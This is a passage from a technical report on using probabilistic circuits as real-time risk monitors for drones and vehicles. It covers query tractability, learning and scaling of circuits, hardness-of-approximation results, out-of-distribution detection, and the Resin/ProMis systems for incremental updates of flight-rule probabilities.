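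Even a correct MPE can mislead when variables are continuous. Peharz describes a quantity that lies near −10 with probability 0.999 and in an extremely narrow peak at 9 with probability 0.001. The density is about 0.8 at 9 and 0.2 at −10, so the MPE is 9. When a monitor needs a single position estimate, the mean or median is usually safer.

Marginal MAP requires determinism with respect to the chosen variables alone, meaning that fixing only those variables must leave at most one non-zero input at every sum node whose scope includes any of them. The monitor takes maxima at these nodes and ordinary sums at the others. The drone's circuit meets this condition if the chosen variable is whether a person is there, but not if it is fog, because fog is possible in both branches of the root. *A Compositional Atlas for Algebraic Circuits* (Wang, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2024) calls this property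 marginal determinism and uses it to derive conditions under which marginal MAP is tractable. A designer who wants fast marginal MAP must therefore decide before deployment which variables the monitor will query.

### Structured decomposability

Some questions combine the distribution with a second function of the same variables, such as an event, a cost or another distribution. The program then has to multiply two circuits. This is easy if they are compatible, meaning that their product nodes divide the variables in the same way. A single circuit is structured-decomposable if any two of its product nodes with the same scope split it identically. Multiplying two compatible circuits gives

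[Σᵢ θᵢaᵢ(y)bᵢ(z)] × [Σⱼ φⱼcⱼ(y)dⱼ(z)] = Σᵢ,ⱼ θᵢφⱼ × [aᵢ(y)cⱼ(y)] × [bᵢ(z)dⱼ(z)]

Every term on the right still separates into a part for y and a part for z, so the program can repeat the step further down and produce a decomposable circuit. If the second circuit had grouped half of y with half of z, the terms would not separate. The resulting circuit can be as large as the product of the two original sizes. Two circuits with 10,000 edges each may produce one with 100 million, which takes 0.1 seconds to evaluate at a billion steps a second.

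For a logical event, the second circuit outputs 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. This circuit should be deterministic, because otherwise an outcome that satisfies the condition in two ways might count twice. Multiplying the circuit by the distribution and summing over all the variables gives the event's probability.

Relative entropy, the distance between distributions that Boyen and Koller used for approximate beliefs, is fast to compute only when the two circuits are compatible and both are deterministic. Determinism is needed because relative entropy contains logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum simplifies only when a single term is non-zero.

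### What each query requires

All the rows below assume a smooth and decomposable circuit.

| Query | A monitor's question | Further properties needed | What remains hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals and conditionals | How likely is harm, given these readings? Is it above 0.005? | None | Nothing, once a small circuit exists |
| MPE | What is the likeliest complete account of all the faults? | Determinism | Circuits whose components overlap |
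| Marginal MAP | What are the two nearest cars most likely to do? | Marginal determinism for those cars' variables | Most other choices of variables |
| Probability of a count | Will at least five of ten vehicles brake? | None | Nothing, once a small circuit exists |
| Probability of a logical event | Will any two vehicles with crossing paths both fail to give way? | A compatible, deterministic circuit for the event | Events with no small circuit of this kind |
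| Expectations | How many people are likely to be in the zone? What damage should we expect? | None for means and variances; a compatible circuit for a general cost | Costs with no small compatible circuit |
| Comparison of two distributions | Has traffic changed since the model was trained? | Compatibility, plus determinism for relative entropy | Circuits that split the variables differently |

The junction described earlier shows why the probability of a logical event can still be hard to compute. Its vehicles give way independently of one another, so the distribution is a single product node and has every property in the table. But computing the probability that the junction is safe requires counting a formula's solutions, and the hard part is building a small circuit for that formula.

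Marginal MAP is also NP-hard on deterministic circuits in general, because these circuits can compactly represent the polytrees for which Park and Darwiche proved it hard. Finding a small circuit for the distribution can be hard too. Leland and Choi (2025) prove in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits* that even approximating an arbitrary distribution with a model whose marginals are fast to compute is NP-hard.

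### Older models as circuits

Many established models are special cases of probabilistic circuits. A Gaussian mixture is one sum node over Gaussian inputs. A hidden Markov model becomes a circuit when each time step is represented as a layer of sums over the hidden state. Choi and colleagues also include networks of bounded treewidth and several models from work on logic, such as decision diagrams that assign probabilities only to outcomes that a set of rules permits. Sum-product networks, an influential model from 2011, are smooth and decomposable. The arithmetic circuits that compilers produce are usually deterministic as well, which makes MPE easy to compute.

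### Learning a circuit from data

A learning program has to choose the graph and then set its weights and input distributions. The classic method for the graph is LearnSPN, published by Gens and Domingos in 2013. It treats the data as a table with one row per record and one column per variable, and *Outlier Explanation via Sum-Product Networks* (2022) describes its main loop:

1. Test whether the columns fall into independent groups. If they do, create a product node with one input for each group.
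2. If they do not, cluster the rows into similar records and create a sum node with one input for each cluster. The weights are the clusters' shares of the rows.
3. Repeat both steps on each smaller table until single columns remain.

When used for risk monitoring, this method can miss the causes of rare harms. If harm occurs in one record in a thousand, a cluster of 200 records has an 82 per cent chance of containing no harmful records. Harm then looks independent of every other variable in that cluster, so the program models it separately from them. Oversampling dangerous cases helps, as it does when training a neural network.

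Another approach fixes the graph by a simple rule and uses many hidden states to capture dependencies that the rule leaves out. A hidden Chow–Liu tree takes the tree that the Chow–Liu method finds, attaches a hidden variable to each original variable, and links the hidden variables instead of the original ones. In the drone's case, the detector's hidden variable could represent the combination of fog and a person, which the plain tree could not. The trained model might still not capture this combination, because it is rare.

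In a deterministic circuit, each record makes at most one input of each sum node non-zero, so the best weights are simple proportions. Other circuits usually need expectation–maximisation (EM). EM first divides each record among a sum node's inputs in proportion to each input's weight times the probability it assigns to the record. With equal weights and probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, the first input gets 0.8 of the record and the second 0.2. EM then sets each weight to that input's average share and repeats both steps.

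*Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) applies a regularised version of EM to hidden Chow–Liu trees with 100 hidden values per variable. Its roughly 700 training runs on small datasets took 192 hours of GPU time, or only about 16 minutes each.

LearnSPN never revisits a split, so an early mistake stays in the circuit. *SymCircuit* (Ju, 2026) instead trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to write circuits as sequences of symbols. A grammar blocks any symbol that would break smoothness or decomposability. The transformer first learns to imitate circuits from LearnSPN, then improves through reinforcement learning that rewards circuits that fit the data well.

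LearnSPN, the older method, has so far produced better circuits than SymCircuit. On a survey dataset with 16 yes-or-no variables, LearnSPN reached an average log-likelihood of −6.093 and SymCircuit reached −6.105, so LearnSPN's circuit gave a typical record about 1 per cent more probability. On a plant dataset with 69 variables, the figures were −12.98 and −15.77, so LearnSPN's circuit gave a typical record about 16 times as much probability, although SymCircuit was still improving when the run ended.

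SymCircuit can also produce several circuits for the same data, and their disagreement indicates how uncertain the structure is. With ten circuits on the survey data, this disagreement made up 85 per cent of the estimated uncertainty. A monitor could use it as a warning, but it would have to evaluate ten circuits instead of one.

### Sizes and speeds

Circuits run inefficiently on graphics processors because their connections are sparse and irregular. Peharz reports that an early implementation that grouped nodes into larger units was still about 50 times slower than a comparable ordinary neural network. *Einsum Networks* (2020) merged more of the operations and tested models with up to 9.4 million parameters.

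Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck (2024) went much further with PyJuice, the system presented in *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits*. They found that sum nodes took most of the time, largely because the processor kept reloading the same inputs from memory. PyJuice divides the nodes into blocks, loads each input once per block and computes the block as a matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do very fast. The table shows how many seconds PyJuice and two earlier systems took for one training pass over 60,000 records on a single consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

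| Type of circuit | Edges | EiNet | Juice.jl | PyJuice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits (RAT-SPN) | 132 million | 2,445 | 375 | 14 |
| Hidden Chow–Liu tree | 633 million | 5,654 | 143 | 25 |
| Hidden Markov model | 1.17 billion | not tested | out of memory | 40 |
| Image split into regions (PD) | 2.03 billion | out of memory | out of memory | 204 |

The largest circuit took 3.4 milliseconds per record, including weight updates, on a card that processes many records at once. A monitor has only one set of readings to process, so this figure doesn't give its latency. The time needed to read the weights from memory gives a rough lower limit. At four bytes per edge, 2.03 billion edges take up 8 GB, which would take 8 milliseconds to load on a card that reads a terabyte per second. A small onboard computer with a tenth of that speed would need about 80 milliseconds, most of a 100-millisecond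 budget, and the circuit might not fit in its memory.

Special hardware could help. Liu and colleagues mention a 2021 processor design for sparse circuits and a 2023 method that saves energy by replacing multiplications with integer additions. They also store probabilities as logarithms to keep very small values from rounding to zero, which could happen on the fixed-point chip that ran R2U2's networks.

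Enlarging a circuit may improve its fit to the data only slightly. On small patches of photographs, a hidden Chow–Liu tree with 40 million edges needed an average of 4.36 bits to encode each colour value, and one with 174 million edges needed 4.33. Longer training and better settings mattered more. An earlier study using the same type of circuit reached 4.82 bits, although differences in colour processing make that comparison inexact. For a hidden Markov model of short sentences, doubling the number of hidden states from 4,096 to 8,192 reduced perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words, from 8.81 to 8.65. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe such diminishing returns as a general pattern.

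### Unfamiliar readings

Exact inference does not make a circuit reliable when the readings come from a situation unlike the training data. *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (Ventola, Braun and colleagues, 2023) shows that circuits can give wrong answers with high confidence on such data, although researchers had often assumed otherwise. Its remedy is to estimate how much the output would vary if random parts of the circuit were switched off, using a single pass instead of repeated sampling.

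A circuit also provides the probability of the readings themselves, but treating a low value as the sign of trouble can miss faults, because unfamiliar data sometimes get a higher probability than normal data. Suppose 100 independent sensors each read "normal" 90 per cent of the time. A typical set of readings has about ten abnormal values. If a fault freezes every sensor at "normal", the resulting readings are about 3.5 billion times as probable as any one set with ten abnormal values, so the check misses the fault.

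Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also use the probabilities at many nodes inside the circuit. They average each node's probability over a batch of observations and measure how far these averages are from the values that the circuit itself predicts. In the frozen-sensor example, the averages at the nodes for single sensors would all be too high. If the circuit is structured-decomposable, a program can compute the predicted values and the alarm threshold in advance, without keeping any training data. The nodes that deviate also indicate which variables have changed.

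This test outperformed checks based only on the root when applied to tabular data and images of handwritten digits. But it handles only discrete variables and assumes that the observations in a batch are independent. Ten readings a drone takes within one second are not independent, so the threshold would need adjusting to avoid false alarms.

### Circuits in a safety loop

There is little evidence that learned circuits work in safety monitors. The spacecraft power system and the aircraft tests described earlier used circuits compiled from networks that engineers built by hand.

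*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) gives the closest example with a learned circuit, a simulated robot that carries a milk carton from a kitchen counter to a table. A planner proposes where the robot should stand and which arm it should use, and a separate tester accepts or rejects the plan. After a rejection, the circuit identifies which of the five variables seems most anomalous and suggests a better range for it. The planner then tries once more within that range.

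The circuit is a sum over 53 boxes in the space of possible plans, and it treats the variables as independent inside each box. A program learned the circuit from 1,742 successful runs. Before the robot starts, another check confirms that the boxes do not overlap on the variables in question, which guarantees that later queries are exact and take polynomial time.

Over 5,000 tasks, the circuit's advice reduced rejected attempts from 97 to 87, a difference that could be due to chance. With a deliberately degraded planner, rejected attempts fell from 4,280 to 2,674, and the average recovery time fell from 35.5 to 16.3 seconds. These times cover the whole recovery, so they do not show whether the circuit itself could meet a deadline of tens of milliseconds.

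The circuit learned only from successes, so it does not estimate the probability of harm. The tester makes the safety decision. The circuit gives no advice on a plan whose values all lie outside the ranges seen in training. This check is exact because the boxes have hard edges and the circuit assigns zero probability beyond them, but a dangerous new combination of values within those ranges would pass it.

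## What compact circuits cannot represent

Marginal queries take time proportional to a circuit's size, so the monitor can only use circuits small enough to answer within its latency limit. The accuracy of its risk estimates depends on how closely such a circuit can match the true distribution. Some distributions have no small circuit of the required kind, and even when a good circuit exists, finding it can be intractable.

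### Dividing the variables the wrong way

Suppose there are 20 pairs of vehicles, and in each pair the follower brakes exactly when the leader does. Each leader brakes with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A circuit that keeps each pair together is a single product of 20 small parts, but one whose top level separates the leaders from the followers needs a separate product for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of braking leaders, because a product node treats its inputs as independent.

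A structured-decomposable circuit always splits a given set of variables in the same way, so it can become very large when different situations call for different splits. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2026) proves that some functions have polynomial-size decomposable circuits but no polynomial-size structured-decomposable ones.

They also trained structured-decomposable circuits on two sets of artificial sequences, one in which symbols repeat their neighbours and one in which they repeat symbols from further back. The circuits differed only in the order in which they grouped the variables. When the order suited the data, the average loss per symbol was about 3.15, close to a transformer's 3.02. With the wrong order it was about 6.29, so the circuit gave the correct next symbol about 1/23 of the probability it gave with the right order.

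Dropping structured decomposability avoids this problem, but at the cost of efficient multiplication of circuits.

### A condition on rows and columns

Determinism makes the most probable explanation (MPE) fast to find but can make a circuit exponentially larger. One example is the Sauerhoff function, which takes an n-by-n grid of true-or-false cells. A row or column is "good" if its number of true cells is divisible by three. The function is true if the number of good rows is odd, the number of good columns is odd, or both.

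A circuit can check the rows one at a time, tracking only the current row's count modulo 3 and whether the number of good rows so far is odd, which makes six combinations. The columns work the same way. A sum node joins the two parts, and the whole circuit's size is proportional to the number of cells. But this sum is not deterministic, because a grid can satisfy both parts at once. Any deterministic, decomposable circuit for the condition has a size exponential in n.

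Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Tractable Probabilistic Models*, show that even approximating a distribution can require an exponentially large circuit. Their target is the distribution that the small circuit defines over grids satisfying the condition. They measure error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A deterministic, decomposable circuit still needs exponential size when the allowed error is almost 1/16. The result does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other conjecture.

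The proof turns a good approximation into a simple description of the condition. If a deterministic circuit is within the allowed distance, we can keep only the grids to which it gives at least half the probability of a uniform draw. Membership in this set agrees with the condition on at least three quarters of all grids. A small deterministic circuit would divide the set into a small number of non-overlapping "rectangles", each of which combines every setting in some list for one group of cells with every setting in another list for the rest. Sauerhoff had already proved that even such a rough match takes exponentially many rectangles.

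The theorem rules out a general guarantee that deterministic circuits can be compact. It gives no reason to think that driving data in particular need large ones, since nobody expects traffic to depend on whether a row count is divisible by three.

### Approximation when only marginals must be fast

A risk monitor needs marginals but not the most probable explanation (MPE). Leland and Choi prove that it is NP-hard to find a model with fast marginals that approximates a target distribution to within any fixed distance below 1/4. The target may be unnormalised, meaning its values need not add up to one.

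The proof is another reduction from SAT. Given a formula, add a new variable Y and consider two kinds of assignment:

- Y is true and the other variables satisfy the formula.
- Y is false and all the other variables are true.

There is only one assignment of the second kind. If the formula has m solutions and the target distribution is uniform over all these assignments, Y is true with probability m/(m + 1). This is 0 if the formula has no solution and at least 1/2 otherwise. A model within a distance of 1/4 therefore assigns Y a probability below 1/4 if the formula has no solution and above 1/4 if it has one. Since marginals are fast to compute, comparing this probability with 1/4 solves SAT quickly. The earlier formula (a or b) and (not a or c) has four solutions, so Y has probability 0.8 and the model must assign it more than 0.55.

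A relative entropy below 1/8 guarantees a distance below 1/4, so achieving that is NP-hard too.

The reduction needs an unnormalised target because the formula specifies which assignments are possible but does not directly give their number. Posteriors have this form, since a Bayesian network does not directly give the probability of the evidence. The proof does not cover programs that learn from samples of the target, because a few samples would show whether Y is ever true.

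Leland and Choi conclude that small models with fast marginals cannot approximate every distribution unless P equals NP. Their reduction, however, concerns finding such a model, so a small circuit might always exist even if no fast program can find it.

### Small distance, wrong risk

If a circuit is within distance ε of the true distribution, its probability for any event is within ε of the true one. Leland and Choi show that this guarantee does not extend to conditional probabilities. Suppose an unusual combination of readings occurs once in 1,000 cases:

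| | Readings and harm | Readings, no harm | All other cases | Risk given the readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 0.0009 | 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Circuit | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.999 | 0.1 |

The distance is only 0.0008 and the relative entropy about 0.0018, but the circuit gives a risk of 0.1 when the true risk is 0.9.

In general, the error in a conditional probability can be as large as the distance divided by the probability of the evidence. Most monitors constantly receive rare evidence. With twenty yes-or-no sensors, as in the rejection-sampling example, a complete set of readings has a probability of about one in a million, so a distance of 0.0008 guarantees nothing about the risk for any particular set.

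Over readings drawn from the true distribution, the mean error in the risk is at most twice the distance, or 0.0016. Large errors must therefore be rare, but they can all occur on the dangerous readings.

Rare harms cause a similar problem even when the monitor does not condition on evidence. Leland and Choi construct approximations that divide the probability of one rare event by a constant and barely change anything else. If the event is a one-in-a-million harm and the constant is 1,000, the approximation's distance from the true distribution is only about one in a million, but the monitor underestimates the risk by a factor of 1,000.

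### Negative weights and squares

Some researchers have tried to make small circuits more expressive by relaxing the rules for sum nodes. An ordinary sum node takes a weighted average, so its output always lies between its smallest and largest inputs. In the drone's circuit, the probability of harm is 0.3 in one branch and 0.001 in the other, so no readings can bring the risk below 0.001. A circuit with few components therefore has trouble when the readings almost determine the outcome. Zhao and colleagues replaced the averaging step of a hidden Markov model with the kind of output layer used in language models. On a small collection of text, this made it about as accurate as a two-layer transformer, but the change removes the weighted sums that exact marginals depend on.

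Negative weights keep the sums and allow subtraction. For example, a wide bell curve minus a narrow one describes the positions of vehicles that steer around an obstacle. Since subtraction could produce negative probabilities, a squared circuit uses the square of its output f:

Pr(x) = f(x)² / Σ f(x′)²

where the sum runs over all assignments x′. To compute this sum efficiently, a program multiplies the circuit by itself, which requires structured decomposability and can square the circuit's size.

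Squared circuits can be exponentially smaller than structured-decomposable circuits with non-negative weights. Wang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *On the Relationship Between Monotone and Squared Probabilistic Circuits*, prove that the reverse also happens. For example, three yes-or-no variables can be the binary digits of a number k from 0 to 7, with the probability of k proportional to k + 1. A circuit with non-negative weights needs only four components, a uniform one and, for each digit, one in which that digit is always 1. With d digits, it needs only d + 1. A squared circuit has to output √(k + 1) times a fixed constant, with either sign, for every k. As d grows, these roots include those of many different primes, and no prime's root is a combination of the others with rational coefficients. Wang and Van den Broeck use this to show that the squared circuit's size must grow exponentially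 with the number of digits.

Both they and Loconte, Mengel and Vergari (2025), in *Sum of Squares Circuits*, therefore propose models that add up several squares and can be exponentially smaller than either kind alone. Marginals are fast to compute in these models, so Leland and Choi's hardness result also applies to them. Negative weights also make sampling harder. A program can sample from an ordinary mixture by picking a component at random and then sampling from it, but *How to approximate inference with subtractive mixture models* explains that this does not work when some weights are negative.

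### Slanted boundaries

Sidheekh and Natarajan relax the rules in another way, with sum nodes that pick the component with the nearest reference point. The resulting boundaries are slanted, which suits many hazards because they depend on more than one variable at once. For example, whether a car can stop in time depends on both its speed and the gap ahead.

The conflict with exact inference appears even with two variables. If the reference points are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the boundary is the line x₁ = x₂. To integrate over the region above it, a program has to integrate x₂ from x₁ upward. The inner integral then depends on x₁, so the double integral does not split into one factor for each variable, even if the component treats the variables as independent.

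Sidheekh and Natarajan restore exact inference by building every region from separate regions for the groups of variables that the product nodes keep apart. With K regions per group and two groups at each product, inference takes up to about K² times as long as on an ordinary circuit of the same size. Accuracy also suffers, because a boundary such as x₁ + x₂ = c has to be approximated in steps when the two variables belong to different groups.

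The version with slanted boundaries fits one box inside each region and another around it, then computes its lower and upper bounds from them. The table shows the average log-likelihoods of hidden Chow–Liu trees on four standard datasets, where higher is better.

| Dataset | Variables | Ordinary circuit | Aligned regions, exact | Slanted regions, lower bound | Slanted regions, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
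| power | 6 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 5.10 | 6.77 |
| gas | 8 | 7.22 | 7.07 | 10.57 | 13.17 |
| hepmass | 21 | −20.36 | −20.35 | −19.10 | −1.61 |
| miniboone | 43 | −25.43 | −25.36 | −26.46 | −8.95 |

The aligned version was about as accurate as the ordinary circuit. Slanted regions fitted the power data better, giving a typical record at least 90 times as much probability. But the gap between the bounds grows quickly with the number of variables, from a factor of about 5 for power to about 40 million for miniboone. Splitting the boxes into smaller ones tightens the bounds, but the computation required also grows rapidly with the number of variables.

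### From answering queries to fitting the model

A small enough learned circuit lets the monitor meet its deadline, but the hard part is then fitting the circuit to the true distribution. If the fit is poor, the monitor still produces a result on time, and the error can't be detected from its calculations because they are exact for the circuit.

An experiment by Zhao and colleagues shows that training can fail to find good weights even when they exist. They joined two circuits with different variable orders under one sum node and tested them on a mixture of two kinds of artificial sequence. When they first trained each half on the kind that suited it, the loss was 5.43. When they trained the same structure all at once, the loss was 6.12, little better than the 6.22 of the best circuit with a single order. On a standard collection of newspaper text, neither method noticeably improved the result.

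Designers fit a circuit before deployment, so they can use held-out data to find a poor fit before the system flies, whereas a missed deadline happens in flight. They can also spend a month of computation on a circuit that will be used for years, and they need only one good fit, not a program that can fit every distribution. However, extra time does not help when no sufficiently small circuit exists, as with deterministic circuits for large Sauerhoff grids.

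A circuit's error is hard to measure when the true distribution is unknown, as it is for real-world data. Circuits are usually scored by the average log-likelihood of held-out records. The relative entropy between the truth and the circuit is the gap between this score and the score that the true distribution would get. Without the second score, designers can tell whether one circuit fits better than another, but not whether either is close to the truth. If the circuit approximates a known Bayesian network, they can estimate the gap by sampling from the network and comparing the probabilities that the network and the circuit give to each sample.

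A circuit can also make serious errors despite a good average score, as the drone's tree approximation did. The circuit that gave a risk of 0.1 instead of 0.9 lost only 0.0018 in average log-likelihood, about a seventh of the already small difference between LearnSPN and SymCircuit on the survey data.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk given specific readings is below 0.005, the designer needs about 600 cases with those readings and no harm in any of them. If the readings occur once in 1,000 records, this takes about 600,000 held-out records. If they occur once in a million, it takes about 600 million. A simulator can produce such cases on demand, for example by generating only landings in fog, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator.

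## Updating exact answers as sensor data arrive

A compiled circuit repeats all its additions and multiplications whenever a reading changes, even if most of its inputs are unchanged. A drone's map of hospitals may stay the same for the whole flight, while the position of a nearby drone changes several times a second. A monitor can store the results of calculations that depend only on rarely changing inputs and redo the rest. This keeps the answer exact and speeds up the average update, but it speeds up the slowest update much less, and the slowest update determines whether the monitor meets its deadline.

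### Rules with probabilities

The research on this approach uses probabilistic logic programs, which consist of facts, each with a probability, and rules that derive conclusions from those facts. In *Probabilistic Mission Design for Neuro-Symbolic Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2025) write flight regulations this way. Under one of their rules, a drone is within its operator's line of sight if it is less than 50 metres away in fog or less than 100 metres away in clear air.

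Suppose fog has a probability of 0.1, and the estimated distance follows a bell curve with a mean of 80 metres and a standard deviation of 20. The distance is then under 50 metres with probability 0.067 and under 100 with probability 0.841, so the rule holds with probability

0.1 × 0.067 + 0.9 × 0.841 = 0.76

In general, the software uses weighted model counting to add up the probabilities of all combinations of facts that make the conclusion true.

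The system, called ProMis, computes the probability that a drone would satisfy all the rules at each point on a grid. Subtracting this probability from one gives the probability of breaking at least one rule, which is not the same as the probability of harm. Some of the facts it uses come from neural networks that analyse images. Others come from maps with uncertain positions, so ProMis shifts the map at random 50 times and measures how much each distance varies.

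Operators and regulators can read such rules and change a distance limit without retraining anything. Kohaut and colleagues also had a language model translate plain English into rules. The compiler catches syntax errors but not well-formed rules with the wrong meaning.

### Storing what changes slowly

In February 2026, researchers in Germany and the Netherlands introduced Resin, a rule language for inputs that arrive at different times, and Reactive Circuits, which compute the probabilities. A Resin program declares input signals, rules and the targets whose probabilities it should output. To find the risk of harm given the evidence, a designer could define one target for the evidence and another for the evidence together with harm, then divide the second probability by the first, as before.

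A small example from Resin's developers has three independent signals, a, b and c. The target d is true if b is true and exactly one of a and c is true:

Pr(d) = Pr(a) × Pr(b) × Pr(not c) + Pr(not a) × Pr(b) × Pr(c)

This takes four multiplications and one addition. Now suppose that a changes five times a second, and b and c once a second each. The circuit stores two products that do not involve a:

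- m₁ = Pr(b) × Pr(not c)
- m₂ = Pr(b) × Pr(c)

When the probability of a changes, the circuit only computes Pr(a) × m₁ + Pr(not a) × m₂, which takes three operations. With probabilities of 0.1 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.2 for c, m₁ is 0.4, m₂ is 0.1 and d has probability 0.13. If the probability of a rises to 0.2, the circuit reuses m₁ and m₂ and gets 0.16.

| Signal | Changes per second | Operations per change, full recomputation | Operations per change, stored products |
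|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| c | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total per second | 7 | 35 | 25 |

The gain is 35 / 25, or 1.4. For a general circuit, let λₙ be the rate at which signal n changes, Ω the number of operations in a full evaluation, and ωᵢ the number needed to recompute stored result i. Then

gain = Σₙ λₙ Ω / Σₙ (λₙ × Σᵢ ωᵢ)

where the sum over i covers only the results that depend on signal n. The gain is never below 1, because a change cannot affect more than the whole circuit. It is large when the signals that change most often affect only a small part of the calculation.

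While it runs, a Reactive Circuit estimates how often each signal changes, using a Kalman filter to track the time between changes. It groups signals whose rates fall into the same band. When a signal moves to another band, the circuit rearranges its formula using the distributive law, a(b + c) = ab + ac, which leaves the result unchanged. A wrong rate estimate can therefore make the circuit slower but not less accurate. In tests with rates that jumped every 20 measurements, the filter followed the jumps, but more signals ended up in the wrong group when the bands were narrow.

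The formula for the gain counts only the arithmetic inside the circuit. It leaves out the time spent estimating rates and rearranging the formula.

### Seven drones and two million combinations

Resin's developers simulated seven drones that leave a shared parking area, fly to random places and return. Navigation software estimates each drone's position in two dimensions, with some uncertainty. The program's only rule is that the situation is unsafe if any two drones are less than 25 metres apart. Seven drones form 21 pairs, each of which is either too close or not, so 2²¹ − 1 combinations (about 2.1 million) have at least one pair too close and satisfy the rule.

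The experiment compared three ways of updating the risk:

- adding up all the combinations again after every change
- evaluating the whole circuit again after rearranging it by rate
- rearranging the circuit and recomputing only the results that a change affects

Rearranging alone gave a large speedup, and recomputing only the affected results made the monitor several orders of magnitude faster than adding up all the combinations.

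Adding up the combinations is a very weak baseline, however. Each one is a product of 21 probabilities, so an update takes about 44 million operations. If the 21 events are independent and pair i is too close with probability pᵢ, the monitor can instead compute

Pr(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₁)

The program already receives the probability that each pair is far enough apart, so it needs only 20 multiplications and one subtraction. This takes about two million times fewer operations and requires no storage between updates.

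An ordinary circuit, which only adds and multiplies, can also do this in only 40 operations. It processes the first pair, then the remaining pairs only in the case where the first is far enough apart, and so on. The compiler that Chavira and Darwiche used looks for this kind of case distinction. The designer could also make "safe" the target, which only one combination satisfies.

If only one drone is flying, only six distances change. A two-layer circuit can then group the combinations by those six events and store the rest. This leaves 64 groups and 447 operations per update, about 100,000 times fewer than the full sum but still 21 times as many as the simple product. When only one distance changes, storing the product's partial results in a balanced tree reduces its 21 operations to at most five multiplications and the subtraction.

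Most of the reported speedup could therefore have come from a better formula. The experiment did not compare Reactive Circuits with a circuit from a standard compiler, so it does not show how much they would improve on one. The choice of formula matters more for larger swarms. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and listing all 35 trillion unsafe combinations at a billion a second would take almost ten hours, while the product needs 45 operations.

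### Distances that share a drone

The product is correct only if the 21 events are independent, but the distances from drone A to B and from A to C both depend on A's position. According to the *Resin* documentation on PyPI, Resin turns each comparison, such as "distance under 25", into an independent input. Its result is therefore exact only for a model that ignores this dependence.

Suppose B and C hover 30 metres apart, and A approaches along the line midway between them, so it is always equally far from both. If each distance is under 25 metres with probability 0.1, the true risk that A is that close to at least one of them is also 0.1, because both events happen together. Treating the events as independent gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

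If B and C are instead 60 metres apart and A is somewhere on the straight line between them, A cannot be within 25 metres of both. With the same two probabilities, the true risk is their sum, 0.2, while assuming independence again gives 0.19.

With seven drones, the independent model gives positive probability to impossible arrangements. In two dimensions, one drone cannot be less than 25 metres from each of the other six while those six are all at least 25 metres from one another. Seen from the first drone, at least two of the six would lie in directions no more than 60 degrees apart, so they would be less than 25 metres from each other.

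For a rule of the form "at least one of these events", the true risk lies between the largest of the individual probabilities and their sum, provided those probabilities are right. With 21 pairs, assuming independence can therefore overestimate the risk by a factor of up to 21, but can't underestimate it by more than about 37 per cent. The underestimate is much smaller when the risks are small. If each pair is too close with probability 0.001, assuming independence gives a risk of 0.0208, and the true risk is at most 0.021.

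When a rule requires several events at once, assuming that the events are independent can make its computed probability too low. For the two trucks that always brake together, assuming independence gave a probability a hundred times too low.

A monitor could instead sample the drones' positions, which accounts for the geometry but introduces sampling error. When facts share a discrete cause such as fog, the designer can add that cause to the program and make the facts depend on it.

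### Flight rules over New York

In *Right in Time*, Kohaut, Flade and colleagues (2026) combine ProMis with Reactive Circuits. Their test covers about 64 square kilometres of New York City, with recorded vessel traffic and simulated drones. The published program allows a drone to be at a point if all of these hold:

- The point is over water or a park, or within 35 metres of a primary road. A separate rule also permits points within 15 metres of a primary road.
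- It is more than 200 metres from a hospital.
- It is more than 100 metres from any vessel and from any other drone.

The rules use only the distances to the nearest vessel and the nearest drone, so the formula does not grow with the amount of traffic.

The monitor evaluates these rules on a grid of 200 by 200 points. The earlier version of ProMis took about 42 seconds per update on a desktop processor, while the new one completes roughly ten updates a second. A simulated drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 1.2 kilometres in 42 seconds but about 3 metres in a tenth of a second. The drones report their positions twice a second and move 14 metres between reports, so the age of the data now matters more than the computing time.

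Stored results probably account for little of this roughly 420-fold speedup. The published rules contain seven yes-or-no conditions, and only 15 combinations of them satisfy all the requirements. Computing their total probability takes 104 operations per point, or about 4.2 million for the whole grid. At a billion operations a second, that would take about 4 milliseconds, so the sum cannot account for the 42 seconds.

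The old version spent about a millisecond on each point. According to the 2025 paper, ProMis builds a logic program, finds the combinations that satisfy it, and spends roughly half its time estimating distances and other inputs. The new version compiles the rules once and applies each operation to all grid points at once. Kohaut and colleagues credit both this vectorisation and the stored results, but did not test them separately.

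Treating comparisons as independent also affects the two rules about primary roads. Any point within 15 metres of a road is also within 35 metres of it, so the 15-metre rule should change nothing. Suppose the distance is under 35 metres with probability 0.5 and under 15 metres with probability 0.1. Treating these as independent would give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55 that at least one holds, instead of the correct 0.5. If the New York program handles comparisons as Resin's documentation describes, it overstates the probability that the drone is allowed to be there.

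The grid is also coarse for these rules. If it is evenly spaced, neighbouring points are about 40 metres apart, so a strip extending 15 metres either side of a road could fit between them. Kohaut and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed grid can be inaccurate when the monitor needs fine detail. A finer grid takes more time, because halving the spacing quadruples the number of points. The method in the 2025 paper reduced the error for a given number of points by adding points where the result was most uncertain.

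### Small changes and busy moments

The New York monitor ignores any change of 0.003 or less in an input. This saves a lot of computation, but the result is no longer exact for the latest data. If the limit applies to probabilities and the monitor compares each new value with the last one it used, each ignored change can shift the result by up to 0.003. Seven such changes could shift it by 0.021, about four times the landing drone's alarm threshold.

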